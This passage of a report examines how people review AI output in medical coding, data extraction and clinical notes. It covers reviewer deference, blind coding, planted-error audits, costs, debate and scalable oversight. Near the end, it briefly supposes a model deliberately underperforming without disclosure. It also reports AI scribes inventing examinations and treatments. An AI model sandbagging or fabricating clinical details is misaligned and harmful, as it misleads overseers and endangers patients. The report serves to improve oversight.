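The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so reviewers could have caught all of these mistakes. In another table, the suggestion was right, but reviewers needed to know two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% of them judged it correctly, so review can also damage good records.

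A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no difference. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. When reviewers had to type in the right value after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, whether right or wrong. A team should therefore avoid making it more work to reject a suggestion than to accept it.

Professionals also defer to wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received suggestions while assigning standard categories to 50 mammograms, a task much like coding. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

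| Radiologist's experience | Right category after a right suggestion | Right category after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Neither experiment measured how people would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation that did have such a baseline, in which wrong AI advice lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 223 health professionals to significantly below it.

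### Assisted and unaided work

Overall accuracy has to be considered separately, because most suggestions are right. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting data from 63 medical studies. In one, a person checked values extracted by older Claude models, and in the other, people did all the work. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a similar but much smaller test with two researchers. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, gave 15 health workers a tool that suggested five to seven diagnosis codes at a time.

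| Study | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Time saved with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | 89.0% | 91.0% | 41 minutes per study (median) |
| *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* | 80% | 85% | 27% |
| Chomutare and colleagues, long notes | 62% | 67% | 46% |
| Chomutare and colleagues, short notes | 60% | 70% | No significant change |

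The accuracy gains in the coding trial could be due to chance, because the trial covered only 300 notes. In the largest study, major errors were about equally common with AI (2.5%) and without it (2.7%).

Assisted reviewers can do well despite accepting wrong suggestions because people working alone also make many mistakes. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* explains the better results of assisted reviewers by noting that a person searching a long chart may stop at the first plausible value or overlook a mention. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, researchers found six items that a model had left out of its draft notes. When six physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases.

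A small calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose people code 80% of records correctly on their own, 95% when they see a correct suggestion and 40% when they see a wrong one. If the model is right for 90% of records, assisted coders will code 89.5% correctly, but more than half of their errors will be on records that the model got wrong. If the model is right for less than about 73% of records, people will do better without it.

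Reviewers assisted by a model tend to make errors similar to the model's. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more systematic mistakes when correcting machine labels and more random ones when working alone. An assisted team can therefore have a lower error rate than an unassisted one and still distort comparisons between groups more.

Coders may also come to rely on suggestions quickly. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-week trial with ten professional coders at a Taiwanese hospital. The share of records coded with AI help rose from 37% in the first month to 91% in the third. All three models saved time. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most, although its F1 score on the trial's records was 53%, compared with at least 75% for BioMistral. PubMedGPT-2 may have suggested fewer codes to read, or the coders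 may have checked its codes less carefully. The paper reports that accuracy held up, but the trial's main results cover time and satisfaction, not how often coders accepted a wrong code.

The same gap exists for AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the drafts from three commercial products. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination, which could not have taken place. Clinicians are supposed to correct such errors before signing, but *From authoring to editing* points out that published evaluations measure time and workload, not whether clinicians catch the errors.

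Limited evidence suggests that reviewers catch many errors. In the discharge-note study, a model invented a splint and a dressing for one patient, and five of six physicians removed them. The one who didn't was the least experienced. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word is probably easier to notice than an invented detail in fluent prose, and the same paper warns that omissions are especially hard to spot.

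### Deciding before seeing the model's answer

A reviewer who codes a record without seeing the model's answer can't be influenced by it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this influence in 410 people who labelled the themes in quotes from community discussions. People who saw a model's suggestions moved strongly towards them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. The models also appeared more accurate when scored against the assisted labels than against unaided ones.

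These labels were matters of judgement, so the people who changed their answers were not necessarily wrong. In an audit, however, the same tendency to follow the model makes its error rate look too low. If 100 of 1,000 records are wrong and reviewers who see the model's codes accept 40 of the wrong ones, the measured error rate will be 6% instead of 10%.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to make their own decision first. Reviewers can still see the model's answer after they decide. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a language project, annotators committed to a label before seeing the model's, then compared the two and found some items they had overlooked. In the audit of medical calculations by Ye and colleagues, physicians worked out most of the disputed scores from the patient's note alone, without seeing the original or new label.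 Farahat's readers likewise judged job postings without seeing the model's labels.

Blind coding takes longer because coders work without the tool's suggestions. The Scandinavian results imply a median of about 4.5 minutes for a long note without the tool and 2.4 minutes with it. Blind coding of 500 long notes would therefore take about 37 hours instead of 20. That is feasible for an audit sample, but not for a hospital's whole output.

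### Two independent readers

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different errors. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. But some errors are harder for everyone. If half of the errors are hard, and each reader has a 90% chance of catching an easy error and a 30% chance of catching a hard one, each still catches 60% overall, but together they catch only 75%.

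Two readers can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose each finds 30 errors, and 18 of these are the same. Each has found 60% of the other's errors, which suggests a total of 50 (30 × 30 ÷ 18). This calculation assumes that one reader's chance of finding an error doesn't depend on whether the other found it. With the mixture of easy and hard errors above, the readers would share about 22 or 23 finds, and the estimate would be 40 instead of 50.

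The readers must work separately, because a second person who only approves the first person's work may add little. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes a re-check of 100 items in which 26% of the annotations were wrong despite having passed a human quality check. The re-check used a small model's output, so the figure is rough.

One of the two readers can be a model. In *Who Fails Where?*, models and people tended to make different kinds of mistakes on 49 ultrasound reports, so they make a useful pair. The person has to read the records without seeing the model's answers, or the model's mistakes will influence both readings.

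### Showing the source beside the output

Showing the relevant source text next to each value saves the reviewer from having to search for it. Clinicians who tried such a tool in *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) liked being able to jump from a value to its place in the chart, and one said that it "makes it easy to verify". Their comments suggest that the feature is convenient, but don't show whether it helps reviewers catch more errors.

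According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase people's reliance on wrong AI answers, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can very easily catch a wrong blood-test code when the word "urine" appears beside it, but not when the code comes with a paragraph of fluent reasoning about why it is right.

Highlighting can also lead reviewers to skip everything else. Participants in workshops for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool for ultrasound reports, worried that reviewers would skim and be falsely reassured. A highlighted passage may be genuine but lack necessary context. Fox and colleagues found notes that recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly taken it back during the consultation. A reviewer who saw only the sentence that mentioned the treatment would approve the note. When the output omits something,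 there is nothing to link a highlight to, so reviewers have to read the whole source to find the omission.

### Planting known errors

A team can measure what its reviewers miss by planting errors. It alters some correct records, mixes them with the others and counts how many of the altered ones the reviewers catch. If they catch 60% of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones, about 50 real errors were present:

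real errors present = real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught = 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

About 20 real errors therefore remain. This estimate is valid only if the real errors are as easy to catch as the planted ones. Beck and colleagues found that reviewers caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of rule breaches. If a team plants misspelt numbers, but the real errors are rule breaches and reviewers find 30 of them, the team will estimate a total of 37 when the true number is about 97.

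Planting more errors also makes the estimate more precise. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from 36% to 81%, so the 30 real errors they found could be part of a total of 37 to 83. If they catch 60 of 100, the estimated total narrows to between 43 and 60.

Copying the model's past mistakes is safer than inventing new ones, because people are bad at making invented cases as hard as real ones. Fox and colleagues wrote 30 consultations with deliberate traps for AI scribes, but only 18.3% of the resulting notes had a verified failure, compared with 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors.

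Catch rates should also be measured separately for each kind of error. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) planted errors to test a model as the reviewer. The model caught one of ten wrong dates and one of four passages of unrelated text, but none of the values in swapped rows or columns. It cited page numbers to support the swapped values. An overall catch rate would have depended mostly on how many errors of each kind the researchers planted.

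The team has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before anyone uses the data.

### The cost of finding an error

Reading every record becomes less worthwhile as the model improves. The number of records a reviewer reads for each error found is 1 ÷ (error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches). The table assumes a check takes two minutes and a reviewer costs $30 an hour, so each check costs $1 and reading 100,000 records costs $100,000. It also assumes reviewers become less attentive as errors become rarer.

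| Error rate | Share caught | Errors found | Errors left | Cost per error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 80% | 8,000 | 2,000 | $12.50 |
| 1% | 60% | 600 | 400 | $167 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 30 | 70 | $3,333 |

Most of the increase comes from errors becoming rarer. Even if reviewers still caught 80% of errors in the last row, each error found would cost $1,250. The drop in attention is plausible, since someone who has approved 900 correct records in a row will probably expect the next one to be correct, but the catch rates are only illustrative. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people who began with three correct suggestions did not miss more errors afterward than people who began with three wrong ones, although a ten-table task is too short to show the effect of a working day.

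At an error rate of 0.1%, reading every record costs $100,000 and misses 70 of the 100 errors. Reading a random sample of 1,000 records costs $1,000, or $3,000 if reviewers spend six minutes per record and code blind. The sample won't find most of the errors, but it can show that the rate is low. Reading every record still makes sense where one missed error would cost more than a few thousand dollars, as it might for transplant drugs.

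Reviewers find errors with less effort when they check records that the model is unsure about. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts disagreed with 5 of the 40 values with the lowest confidence scores and with none of the 24 values in a random sample. With so few checks in the random sample, however, the error rate for the rest could still be as high as about 12%.

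The volume of notes already makes careful evaluation difficult. During a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 (4.7%). *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, editing all 7,545 notes would take about 570 hours, or 18 hours per physician.

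Reusing approved mappings reduces the volume of human review. Park and colleagues report that their SNOMED CT mapping tool, which relies partly on such reuse, cut manual work by up to 90%. Because a mistaken approval affects every matching record, more than one person should review each mapping before it is approved for reuse. Five terminology experts and a physician reviewed the mappings used as the tool's reference standard in at least two rounds, and two outside physicians then checked the results.

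### When the model knows more than the reviewer

More time and attention don't help a reviewer who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Most people can see that a blood code on a urine test is wrong, but few can choose between two codes that differ only in laboratory method. Supervising a model whose answers the reviewer can't judge is the harder form of scalable oversight, and it will become more common as models learn the terminologies better than their reviewers have.

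Splitting a judgement into simpler questions can let reviewers answer with the knowledge they have. A reviewer who has never used LOINC can still answer "Which fluid did the lab test?", and software can compare the answer with the code's specimen attribute. Ye and colleagues similarly describe medical scoring as finding the relevant facts in a note, then combining them with a fixed rule. A nurse could check the facts while ordinary code applies the rule. Their audit wasn't designed to test whether people judge better this way. Splitting also creates more chances for error. If a judgement has five parts and a reviewer gets each one right 95% of the time, all five will be right only 77% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

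Asking the model for the exact passage that supports its answer also narrows the reviewer's task to judging whether that passage justifies the code, rather than whether the code is the best of 100,000. This doesn't help when the reviewer lacks the knowledge to interpret the passage.

A reviewer can also ask the model questions. In their 2022 study of scalable oversight, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with an unreliable language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. But the help came from the same unreliable model, so a persuasive mistake could mislead the person.

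Debate tries to counter this by having two models argue for rival answers in front of a less knowledgeable judge. For the urine glucose result, one model would defend 2350-7 by quoting "glucose, urine". The other would have to defend 2345-7 without any mention of blood in the record. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges could not read. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Unlike those judges, a medical coder usually has the text but may lack the expertise, so debate could help less with coding. Debate also can't produce the right code if neither model proposes it.

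The closest evidence from clinical records comes from Fox and colleagues, who had two models from different companies try to refute each suspected error in the scribes' notes. A third model decided when the two disagreed. Only 618 of 5,898 suspected errors survived, which left a much shorter list for human review. Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, then judged separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts. They upheld 32 of 33 surviving errors, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected ones they saw to be genuine. The method therefore discarded real errors, though those 13 don't represent all the rejections because the researchers picked them from cases that the models had rated as important.

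Audits usually assume that errors are accidental. If a model deliberately underperformed without disclosing it, selecting records at random for review would still work, because the selection doesn't depend on the model reporting its own failures.

### Who is responsible for the check

Experts interviewed for *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) said that clinicians are ultimately responsible for mistakes in their notes, whether or not AI wrote them. There are no public malpractice cases over AI scribes so far, so the courts have yet to test this.

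Responsibility for codes is more divided. In Scandinavia, according to Chomutare and colleagues, junior doctors commonly assign codes and medical secretaries check them. If a pipeline later extracts codes from a signed note for a research database, the clinician who signed the note may never see those codes, so the organisation that runs the pipeline has to name someone to check them.

Naming a reviewer doesn't ensure that the review happens. The tool in the Scandinavian trial logged every suggestion, how long the coder took and whether they accepted, changed or ignored it. A manager could use such a log to find coders who accept hundreds of suggestions within seconds of opening each note. A longer time is weaker evidence of careful review, because Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between how long people spent on the task and how accurately they judged the suggestions.
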